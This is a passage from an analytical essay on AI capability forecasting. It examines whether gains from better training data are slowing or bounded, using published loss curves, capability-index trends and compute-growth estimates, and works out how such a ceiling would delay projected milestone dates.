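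Anchors with higher compute requirements generally had more room for improvement. The lifetime anchor started at around 10²⁸ FLOP and the evolution anchor at around 10⁴¹. At the assumed rates, algorithmic progress would have taken 20 years or more to reach any of these limits.

Algorithmic progress turned out to be much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her assumption of about 30% a year with Epoch AI's later estimate of about 200%, and calls this difference the main reason her forecast put transformative AI too late. Cotra had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, but assumed slower progress than it found because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a transformative system. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main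 part of the model.

The limits look too low as well. Growth of 200% a year means tripling each year, or gaining 0.48 orders of magnitude, which adds up to about 3 orders of magnitude between July 2020 and the end of 2026. That exceeds the limit for two of the anchors and about equals it for two more. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's limits applied to training a transformative model and the measured rate comes from language modelling. The measured rate also includes gains from better data, which someone guessing at algorithmic progress could easily leave out. Even so, a forecaster who corrected Cotra's growth rate and kept her limits would now predict no further algorithmic progress under the lifetime and short-task anchors.

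### Four errors in applying a limit

A shortage of good text is a reason to limit D, but not to limit progress in optimizers or network designs. Suppose data and other software each add 0.39 OOM a year. With a ceiling of 2 OOM on data alone, software progress over ten years totals 5.6 OOM (3.9 from other software and 1.7 from data). If the forecaster mistakenly applies the same ceiling to the combined 0.78 OOM a year, the total is just under 2 OOM, which lowers effective compute by a factor of about 4,500. Algorithms may have a ceiling too, but it needs its own value and evidence.

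Published rates of software progress normally include gains from data, so a forecaster who wants a separate data term has to subtract d, the data contribution, from the rate first. Otherwise even a bounded data term raises the forecast, although the forecaster introduced the limit to be more cautious. For example, ten years at 0.78 OOM a year gives 7.8 OOM, and adding a data term with a ceiling of 2 OOM raises this to 9.5.

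The share and the total must also measure the same stages of training. Ho's best guess in an Epoch AI essay, a tenfold gain per year, covers all stages, while Patel and Han measured data's share in pretraining alone. Applying their share to Ho's total assumes that data's share is the same in the other stages as in pretraining.

Patel and Han's separately measured gains from data and model recipes sum to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, but the joint gain is only 0.20. A forecaster who added the separate figures would overstate effective compute by a factor of almost six after ten years.

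Even when the joint gain is divided correctly, a forecaster must decide how to credit the overlap between data and recipes. Crediting it to data leaves recipes with 0.02 OOM a year, so a forecast in which data gains stop would have almost no growth from recipes. But recipes improved efficiency by 0.09 OOM a year when Patel and Han held the data fixed, which is the situation such a forecast describes. To estimate what would be lost if data stopped improving, it is better to credit data last, which gives it 0.10 OOM a year instead of 0.18. This is a reason to test values of d below 0.39, towards the bottom of the 0.23 to 0.59 range.

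A ceiling on data gains measured with a small model may not apply to models at commercial scale. If larger models need looser filters, their ceiling for filtering is lower. Greater use of rewritten text could raise their ceiling for synthetic data. If better data also changes the slope of the scaling curve, no single ceiling holds for all model sizes.

A forecaster can include this effect in the renewal rate, s, as long as compute grows steadily. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the ceiling by 0.1 OOM. If compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 OOM, the ceiling falls by 0.06 OOM a year, and the forecaster subtracts that amount from s. If larger models can use more kinds of data, the correction is positive. In either case, the correction shrinks if compute growth slows, so a forecast that includes a slowdown has to change s at the same time.

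## Does the record show data gains slowing?

No public measurement shows gains from better data slowing. This is only weak evidence for the steady assumption, because a slowdown of the expected size would barely show up in the available measurements. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures that make a general stall in software progress look unlikely, but the figures don't separate the effects of data and algorithms.

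### Why a ceiling is hard to detect

Suppose that two years ago better data was adding 0.3 OOM a year to effective compute, and that 2 OOM of further gains remained. Data would have added 0.60 OOM since then under the steady assumption and 0.52 OOM under the bounded formula. The gap is 0.08 OOM, a factor of 1.2. If only 0.5 OOM had remained, the gap would be a factor of 1.8, even though developers would already have used up 70% of it.

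| Years since the starting point | Gap if 2 OOM remained | Gap if 0.5 OOM remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 OOM (1.05×) | 0.07 OOM (1.2×) |
| 2 | 0.08 OOM (1.2×) | 0.25 OOM (1.8×) |
| 5 | 0.44 OOM (2.8×) | 1.02 OOM (11×) |

Published yearly rates of software progress are too uncertain to show gaps this small. The narrowest interval, 1.8 to 6.3 times a year on perplexity, spans 0.54 OOM a year, or about 1.1 OOM over two years, which is 13 times the gap of 0.08 OOM.

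Comparing consecutive years is better, because an error that affects every year equally would not hide a change between them. With 2 OOM remaining, data adds 0.28 OOM in the first year and 0.24 in the second. But growth in effective compute would slow by the same 0.04 OOM if training compute grew 3.7-fold in the second year instead of fourfold, and developers rarely disclose enough about their compute to rule that out.

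Benchmark scores also make it hard to tell steady data gains from bounded ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the current version of the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. By the paper's estimate of what compute contributes, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth roughly 9 points. After two years, the steady and bounded forecasts would therefore differ by less than 1 point with 2 OOM of data gains remaining, and by about 2 points with 0.5 OOM remaining. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, is wider than either gap, running from 159.0 to 164.9. Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but with 2 OOM remaining the gap would take more than four years to reach even 3 points.

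Even the largest change of pace in the index so far is hard to date or measure precisely. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Only 17 models set a new record during the four years studied. The 90% interval for the date of the change covers 17 months, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. A drop of 0.04 OOM would be much harder to detect, because it would slow the growth of effective compute by only about 3% if compute grows fourfold a year and software sixfold.

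### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so it should give a clearer view of gains from better text. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's codebase. OpenAI had kept this sample out of the training data.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then changed little for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes how close the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are. In 2026 the loss dropped sharply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

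Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A forecaster who saw only the data to the end of 2025 could reasonably have thought pretraining was near its limit, so almost three years of slow improvement was a poor guide to whether a ceiling existed.

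The change has several possible explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress was delayed and did not permanently speed up, and the average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 0.04 a year, would be a better guide than either line.

The measurement may also be partly responsible. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 3% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 3% higher. That difference would be enough to hide a real improvement during the flat years, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

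### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
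| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

This curve also steepens in 2026, though much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Ending with Fable 5.2 instead gives about 0.03 a year. This comparison is fairer because the earlier models are also dated by release. These rates depend on the endpoints chosen, so they show only that Anthropic's pretraining progress did not obviously slow.

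Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 therefore does not mean that its model predicts text better than OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.732.

### What a loss curve leaves out

Neither curve can be converted into orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute without knowing how much of the loss no model could remove and how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. Suppose the removable loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a small Transformer. OpenAI's improvement from 0.904 to 0.761 would then equal 0.8 OOM if all the loss were removable, but 2.0 OOM if a loss of 0.5 were permanent. A straight line in loss could therefore correspond to either faster or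 slower growth in effective compute.

The curves also plot loss against time instead of training compute. A larger run lowers the loss even if the data and algorithms stay the same. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs.

That chart would still combine gains from algorithms with gains from data. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choosing how much code to include in the training text. Because OpenAI measures loss on code, adding more code could lower its curve even if gains from better data for other skills had reached a ceiling.

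### What Anthropic's compute disclosure adds

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. He thinks such progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the 10²⁶ FLOP limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

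A rough calculation shows why this counts against a general stall in software progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used less than five times as much, or at most 0.68 OOM more. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 157.7 on the ECI, about 31 points above GPT-4. At 9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that gain is 3.5 OOM. If Opus 4.8 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, software supplied at least 2.8 OOM in just over three years, or nearly 0.9 OOM a year, slightly faster than the standard estimate of 0.78.

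The calculation relies on two uncertain inputs. The value of 9 points comes from only twelve Llama models, and Anthropic has not said which Claude models were below the limit. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it, while the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 were not. If so, the models with the lowest losses in 2026 also had the largest training runs, and much of their improvement could have come from compute.

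As in most estimates, "algorithmic progress" here includes better data. Growth of 0.9 OOM a year could be 0.5 from algorithms and 0.4 from data, or 0.8 and 0.1. The disclosure would look the same if data gains had nearly stopped while algorithms improved faster.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also says that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Both he and Kaplan still think compute matters. Kaplan points out that developers need a lot of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Some of a training run's apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute used earlier to prepare its data, as it does with distillation.

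### Reinforcement learning can hide a slowdown

Kaplan's comparison of loss with capability shows how a slowdown in one kind of data gain could go unnoticed. He used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
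| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while capability rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

The Claude models' score on the index rose by 10.5 points in eight months, while their loss stayed the same. That rate, about 16 points a year, is close to the pace of the whole frontier after April 2024. A forecaster who followed only the index would have seen normal progress, although pretraining had contributed no measurable improvement.

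The unchanged loss does not prove that better text had stopped helping, because Anthropic may have built all three models on the same pretrained model and so never tested new text during those months. The unchanged loss also does not show that the data multiplier as a whole stayed the same, since reinforcement learning tasks and graders are data too. Part of the 10.5-point gain probably came from better tasks, and part from better algorithms and more compute for reinforcement learning, but the scores do not show how much came from each.

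In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but the ECI did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from a METR research note that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens when they answer. That benefit affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss. Until researchers understand the mismatch, neither loss nor the ECI can substitute for the other as a measure of data gains.

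### Did progress speed up once or twice?

Forecasters also disagree about what the changes in the ECI's slope mean. The acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

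Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, but several other curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not establish a precise growth rate. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic grading is easy.

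The study does not rule out a ceiling. Six of the eight curves were either a single straight line or could only bend upwards. The researchers wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, and they did not include a curve that levels off.

Progress in Anthropic's models appeared to speed up again in late 2025, possibly because AI coding agents had begun to accelerate the company's research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have gained the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. On this account, each company sped up once. The change in 2024 was mainly a doubling of OpenAI's pace, and Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025.

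METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the later change with access to internal evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued only against a jump after which growth continued at its earlier pace.

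The choice of index also affects the result. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year on the ECI but 23 on the AECI. That difference is far larger than the effect of the ceilings considered above. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI includes more coding and other tasks that require a model to act on its own, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the ECI.

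If reinforcement learning raised each company's pace once, growth could slow when developers run short of useful new tasks. If AI systems are speeding up research, they may also be helping to produce better data, which would raise the renewal rate. The changes of slope are compatible with both explanations. They are also compatible with gains from web text having slowed while other progress more than made up for it.

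### The experiment that would separate the two assumptions

A laboratory could test directly whether data gains are slowing by training models with one fixed recipe on the text collections it used in each year from 2022 to 2026. It would train on each collection with compute budgets of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and measure how much compute each new collection saved compared with the previous one.

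If gains from better data are steady, the yearly savings would stay about the same in orders of magnitude (OOM). If the gains are bounded, starting at a rate of 0.3 OOM a year with 2 OOM remaining, the savings would fall from 0.28 OOM in the first year to 0.15 in the fifth. The comparison needs several compute budgets because, if yearly gains shrank at 10²¹ FLOP but not at 10²³, the apparent ceiling would apply only to small models.

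Patel and Han's experiment is the closest public example, but its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its results are too noisy to show whether data gains are slowing. The error bars on the joint gain from data and recipes are about 0.14 OOM over six years, roughly as large as the predicted fall in the yearly saving. A more precise test would need repeated runs and the best model size for each collection. It should also use questions written after the newest collection, so that no model could have seen the answers.

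Training once on each of the five collections at all three budgets would take about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Repeating the runs and trying several model sizes might raise this to several percent. The main obstacle is that only the laboratories have their old training collections. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish measurements of algorithmic progress that would show how gains vary with scale, and those measurements could include this test.

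Reinforcement learning needs its own version of the experiment. The laboratory would start from the same pretrained model each time, keep the learning algorithm and compute fixed, and change only the tasks and graders. If gains shrank with newer text collections but not with newer tasks, a forecaster could cap the gains from text and let the gains from tasks keep growing.

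## How much later do projected dates fall if data gains are bounded?

A limit on data gains delays the projected date by weeks if the target is near and by years if it is far away. In an illustrative case, the target is a model with a million times today's effective compute, which is 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) away. Training compute adds 0.6 OOM a year, other software adds 0.2, and better data adds 0.3. Research continues at its present speed.

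These rates are invented but close to published estimates. Software as a whole adds 0.5 OOM (3.2-fold) a year, a little less than the 3.5-fold estimate based on time horizons. Data supplies 60% of that gain, within the 30% to 75% range estimated earlier. The 6 OOM target is distant. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%, as in the Llama and Qwen models, 6 OOM would lengthen it roughly 500-fold, for example from one working day to two working years.

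### Four dates for one target

Under the steady assumption, effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year and reaches the target in 6 / 1.1 = 5.5 years. Under the bounded assumption, the forecaster has to find the time t at which all the gains add up to 6:

0.8 × t + L × (1 − exp(−0.3 × t / L)) = 6

The 0.8 is the combined growth of compute and other software, and L is the ceiling on data gains. There is no simple formula for t, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. If the ceiling rises, the forecaster replaces the data term with the version that includes a renewal rate, s.

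| Assumption about data | Years to target | Date, counting from January 2027 | Data gain by then (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5.5 | June 2032 | 1.64 |
| Renewed ceiling, L = 0.5, s = 0.15 | 6.1 | January 2033 | 1.15 |
| Bounded, L = 1 | 6.4 | June 2033 | 0.85 |
| Bounded, L = 0.5 | 6.9 | November 2033 | 0.49 |

A ceiling of 0.5 OOM is a severe limit, since at today's pace developers would use up the remaining gains from better data in 20 months. It still delays the target by only 17 months, because compute and other software keep growing. If new sources of data raise the ceiling by 0.15 OOM a year, half the present rate of gains from data, the delay falls to about seven months.

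Davidson's one-time slowdown has a similar effect to the renewed ceiling. If each improvement in data takes 50% longer starting today, data adds 0.2 OOM a year instead of 0.3, and the target is 6.0 years away. If the slowdown starts in three years, the target is 5.7 years away.

### Where the delay comes from

A short formula gives the delay if developers have used up the data gains before they reach the target. Let G be the distance to the target, R the total growth rate today and d the part of R that comes from data. The steady forecast takes G / R years. Under a ceiling, data supplies L in total, and everything else has to supply the remaining G − L at a rate of R − d, which takes (G − L) / (R − d) years. Subtracting the steady time from the bounded time gives:

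delay = (G × d − L × R) / (R × (R − d))

Dividing the top and bottom by R makes the formula easier to interpret:

delay = (G × d / R − L) / (R − d)

The term G × d / R is the data gain that the steady forecast relies on. In the example, data adds 0.3 OOM a year for 5.45 years, or 1.64 OOM. If only 0.5 OOM is available, the forecast is short by 1.14 OOM. Compute and other software add 0.8 OOM a year, so they take 1.42 years to make up the shortfall. The full equation gives 1.43 years.

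The formula slightly understates the delay because developers approach the ceiling without reaching it. With L = 1, it gives 0.80 years, while the full equation gives 0.98, since developers have gained only 0.85 OOM from data when they reach the target. If L is more than 1.64, the formula gives a negative number, so the forecaster needs the full equation. A ceiling of 2 OOM still delays the target by almost seven months, even though data contributes less than that in the steady forecast, because bounded gains start to slow immediately.

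For a renewed ceiling, the forecaster replaces d in the formula with d − s, except in R, and replaces L with L × (1 − s / d). The denominator becomes R × (R − d + s) because renewed data gains continue. In the example, this gives a delay of 0.60 years, compared with 0.61 from the full equation.

Each additional OOM of distance beyond the point where data gains run out adds d / (R × (R − d)) years to the delay, or about four months in the example. Although the delay keeps growing, the growth rate of effective compute falls by no more than data's share of it, d / R. In the example, the rate falls from 1.1 to 0.8 OOM a year, or 27%. A lower ceiling on data gains makes the slowdown start sooner but does not make it larger, because it does not reduce growth from compute or other software.

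A 27% fall in the growth rate lengthens the wait by about 37%, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the rate. If data gains stopped completely today, the target would be 7.5 years away instead of 5.5. That is the longest delay a ceiling on data gains alone could cause if the other two rates stay the same.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one part of the example. All figures are in years, and the last column is the difference between the steady date and the date with a fixed ceiling of 0.5 OOM.

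| Change to the example | Steady | Renewed, L = 0.5, s = 0.15 | Bounded, L = 1 | Bounded, L = 0.5 | Delay at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Target 1 OOM away | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Target 3 OOM away | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Target 12 OOM away | 10.9 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 3.5 |
| Data adds 0.2, other software 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
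| Data adds 0.5, other software 0.28 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Compute adds 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Compute adds 0.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Compute adds 0.2 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 5.2 |

If a target is 1 OOM away, even a low ceiling on data gains delays the projected date by only about three weeks, because developers would reach the target within a year, before the ceiling had slowed those gains much. A forecaster predicting next year's models can therefore ignore the ceiling. For a target 12 OOM away, the same ceiling delays the projected date by three and a half years.

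Attributing 0.1 OOM a year to other software instead of data halves the delay but leaves the steady date unchanged, since the total is still 1.1 OOM a year. How software progress divides between data and algorithms therefore matters only to a forecaster who expects one of them to slow down, and it is among the least certain inputs.

Faster software progress makes the delay longer. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate suggests that software improves sixfold a year. If data contributes 0.5 OOM of that yearly gain and other software improvements contribute 0.28, the date projected with steady data gains moves 13 months earlier. The date projected with a 0.5 OOM ceiling on total data gains moves only about eight months earlier, almost entirely because other software improves faster, since faster data gains just reach the ceiling sooner.

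Uncertainty about the overall rate of software progress affects the projected date more than any of these ceilings. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gave an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year, or 0.30 to 1.70 OOM. With compute growing at 0.6 OOM a year and no limit on data, that range puts the target 2.6 to 6.7 years away. The ceiling is still worth including because it can only push the date later, while a mistake about the rate could move it either way.

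### How fast is training compute growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. The 90% interval is a factor of 4 to 6, so the 0.6 OOM a year in the example is at the low end. At 0.7 OOM a year, the projected date is 5.0 years away if data gains are steady and 6.1 years away if they have a ceiling of 0.5 OOM.

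Several things could slow this growth. Developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for 0.15 OOM of the yearly increase. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Compute growth would then fall to roughly 0.55 OOM a year unless they added chips faster.

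Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year (0.40 OOM), down from about 6 in 2023. The two companies can outpace the market while their share of it is rising, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production as that share grows. Speeding up production would be difficult, since companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, the example's dates would be 6.7 years away under the steady assumption and 9.2 years away with the low ceiling.

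The row with growth of 0.2 OOM a year is close to the case where training budgets stop growing. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a constant budget would buy 0.17 OOM more compute each year. At 0.2 OOM a year, the steady date is 8.6 years away and the date with the low ceiling is 13.8 years away.

Slower compute and a data ceiling together delay the projected date by more than the sum of their separate delays. Relative to the original example, slower compute alone adds 3.1 years and the ceiling alone adds 1.4, but together they add 8.3. With slower compute, the steady forecast covers a longer period and so includes more data gains, 2.57 OOM instead of 1.64. The other sources also make up the shortfall more slowly, at 0.4 OOM a year instead of 0.8. Data's share of total growth rises from 27% to 43%, so the possible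 long-run slowdown is larger too.

These rows describe compute growth slowing from now on, which is different from correcting an estimate of past growth. For most Claude models released in 2026, Kaplan's disclosure implies that training compute has grown by at most about 0.2 OOM a year since GPT-4. If compute grew that slowly while capabilities improved as observed, software must have improved faster than the usual estimates suggest. A forecaster could keep total growth at 1.1 OOM a year and raise software's part from 0.5 to 0.9, which would leave the steady date at 5.5 years. But if data still supplied 60% of software progress, it would add 0.54 OOM a year, and a ceiling of 0.5 OOM on its total gains would move the date to 9.8 years.

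### What if software slows along with compute?

The example keeps software progress constant when compute growth falls. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, instead assumes that software progress slows too, because researchers improve software by running experiments, which need compute. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so software growth settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for this multiple at OpenAI, which means that 1 OOM of extra experimental compute eventually brings about 0.95 OOM of software progress.

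Whitfill, Snodin and Becker combined this rule with the observation that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. If training and experimental compute rise together, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The data ceiling affects distant targets more for the same reason.

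If compute growth in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.2 OOM a year, then under this rule growth in data and other software also falls to a third, and every wait becomes three times as long. The steady date moves to 16.4 years and the date with a ceiling of 0.5 OOM to 20.7. The ceiling now delays the date by 4.3 years, less than the 5.2 in the table, because data was already contributing less each year.

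The proportional rule is probably too strict for data. Developers need compute to test a new text collection or generate synthetic examples, but they need only money to pay experts and build practice environments. An appendix to the paper accounts for human researchers as well as experimental compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. For a forecaster who treats data separately, 8.6 and 16.4 years are reasonable lower and upper limits for the steady date when compute grows by 0.2 OOM a year.

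Keeping software progress constant is too generous, partly because some improvements work better in larger training runs. In Davidson's made-up example of an AI company, the yearly efficiency gain is about 3.3 times at the scale of the 2026 model but only 2.5 times at the smaller 2025 scale. Without growth in compute, the year's gain would therefore be about a quarter smaller, at 0.40 OOM instead of 0.52. Reducing the gains from other software by a quarter in the slow-compute row would move its dates from 8.6 and 13.8 years to 9.2 and 15.7.

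Each OOM of effective compute may also come to add less capability. In the paper's model, each OOM lengthens the horizon by the same factor, but the Llama and Qwen results level off slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. In the example, a given capability would then take more than 6 OOM to reach, and slower compute growth and a data ceiling would both delay it further. The evidence for levelling off comes from only two model families, and differences in how Meta balanced parameters and text explain some of it.

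### Adjusting a forecast that extrapolates a capability score

Many forecasts extend a straight-line trend in a capability score without mentioning effective compute. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper did this in late 2025. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so three more years of the trend would add 1.65 units by October 2028. *Rosetta Stone* converts this projection to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and warns that the method ignores whatever drives the trend.

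A forecaster can add a data ceiling to such a forecast without converting the score into effective compute. Two inputs are necessary besides the trend itself, g, in points a year. One is f, data's share of the growth in effective compute, which is d / R. The other is τ, the number of years that the remaining data gains would last at today's pace, which is L / d. The expected gain after t years is:

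gain = g × ((1 − f) × t + f × τ × (1 − exp(−t / τ)))

With the example's values of 0.27 for f and 1.67 years for τ, the expression inside the outer brackets comes to 2.56 after three years, so three years of progress with the ceiling are worth 2.56 years of the old trend. If the ceiling starts in October 2025, the gain in Epoch AI's forecast falls from 1.65 units to 1.41. In the paper's conversion to time horizons, each unit multiplies the horizon by about 40, so losing 0.24 units divides it by 2.4, from 17 weeks to 7. Models would reach the original score about seven months late. The adjusted horizon is still well inside the paper's interval.

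A forecaster who expects new data sources to replace half of the present growth would halve the adjustment at every date and project a gain of 1.53 units by October 2028.

The same method works for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI finds has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The standard estimates imply a similar pace. Compute growth of 0.7 OOM a year and software growth of 0.78 total 1.48 OOM, or about 13 points a year at 9 points per OOM. The working value for data gains, 0.39 OOM a year, is 26% of that total, almost the same share as in the example. Once data gains ended, the index would therefore slow from 14 points a year to about 10. The long-run rate would be about 12 points a year if data gains are at the low end of their range (0.23 OOM) and about 8 if they are at the high end (0.59 OOM).

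For a time horizon, it is simpler to adjust the doubling time. The logarithm of the horizon grows linearly, so if data gains supply 27% of that growth, a doubling time of seven months becomes 7 / (1 − 0.27), or 9.6 months, after they end. This method doesn't suit scores on a single benchmark, which flatten as models approach 100%, whatever happens to data. A forecaster could mistake that flattening for a ceiling.

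The choice of trend can matter as much as the ceiling. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI of the best models rose from 126 to 162, or about 11 points a year. Extending that average for three years gives a gain of 34 points, while extending the faster trend since September 2024 gives 42, or 36 with the example's ceiling.

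## What do scenario forecasts assume, and what happens when AI does the research?

The dates so far are based on software research continuing at today's speed. Scenario forecasts drop that assumption and estimate when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast capabilities will then grow. A limit on data gains matters more in these forecasts, because each software gain also speeds up the research that produces the next one. Progress can still accelerate if better data only becomes more expensive to make, but if data gains reach a ceiling, progress on fixed hardware may slow, even with AI systems doing all the research.

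### Four models and their dates

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, and Epoch AI's GATE both take the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) from comparisons with the brain, as Cotra's biological anchors report did, then add automation. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains, both divide AI research into many tasks and forecast how far effective compute must grow between the point where AI can do 20% of them and the point where it can do them all. The calculation forms a loop:

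1. The share of tasks AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers together determine research effort.
2. Research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns.
3. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
4. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, started from METR's time horizon instead of the brain. It extended the trend to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding, and adjusted it for automation and for changes in the growth of labour and compute. The AI Futures Model replaced this method in December 2025 and follows automation in three stages. AI systems first take over coding, then take over "research taste" (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improve themselves without human researchers.

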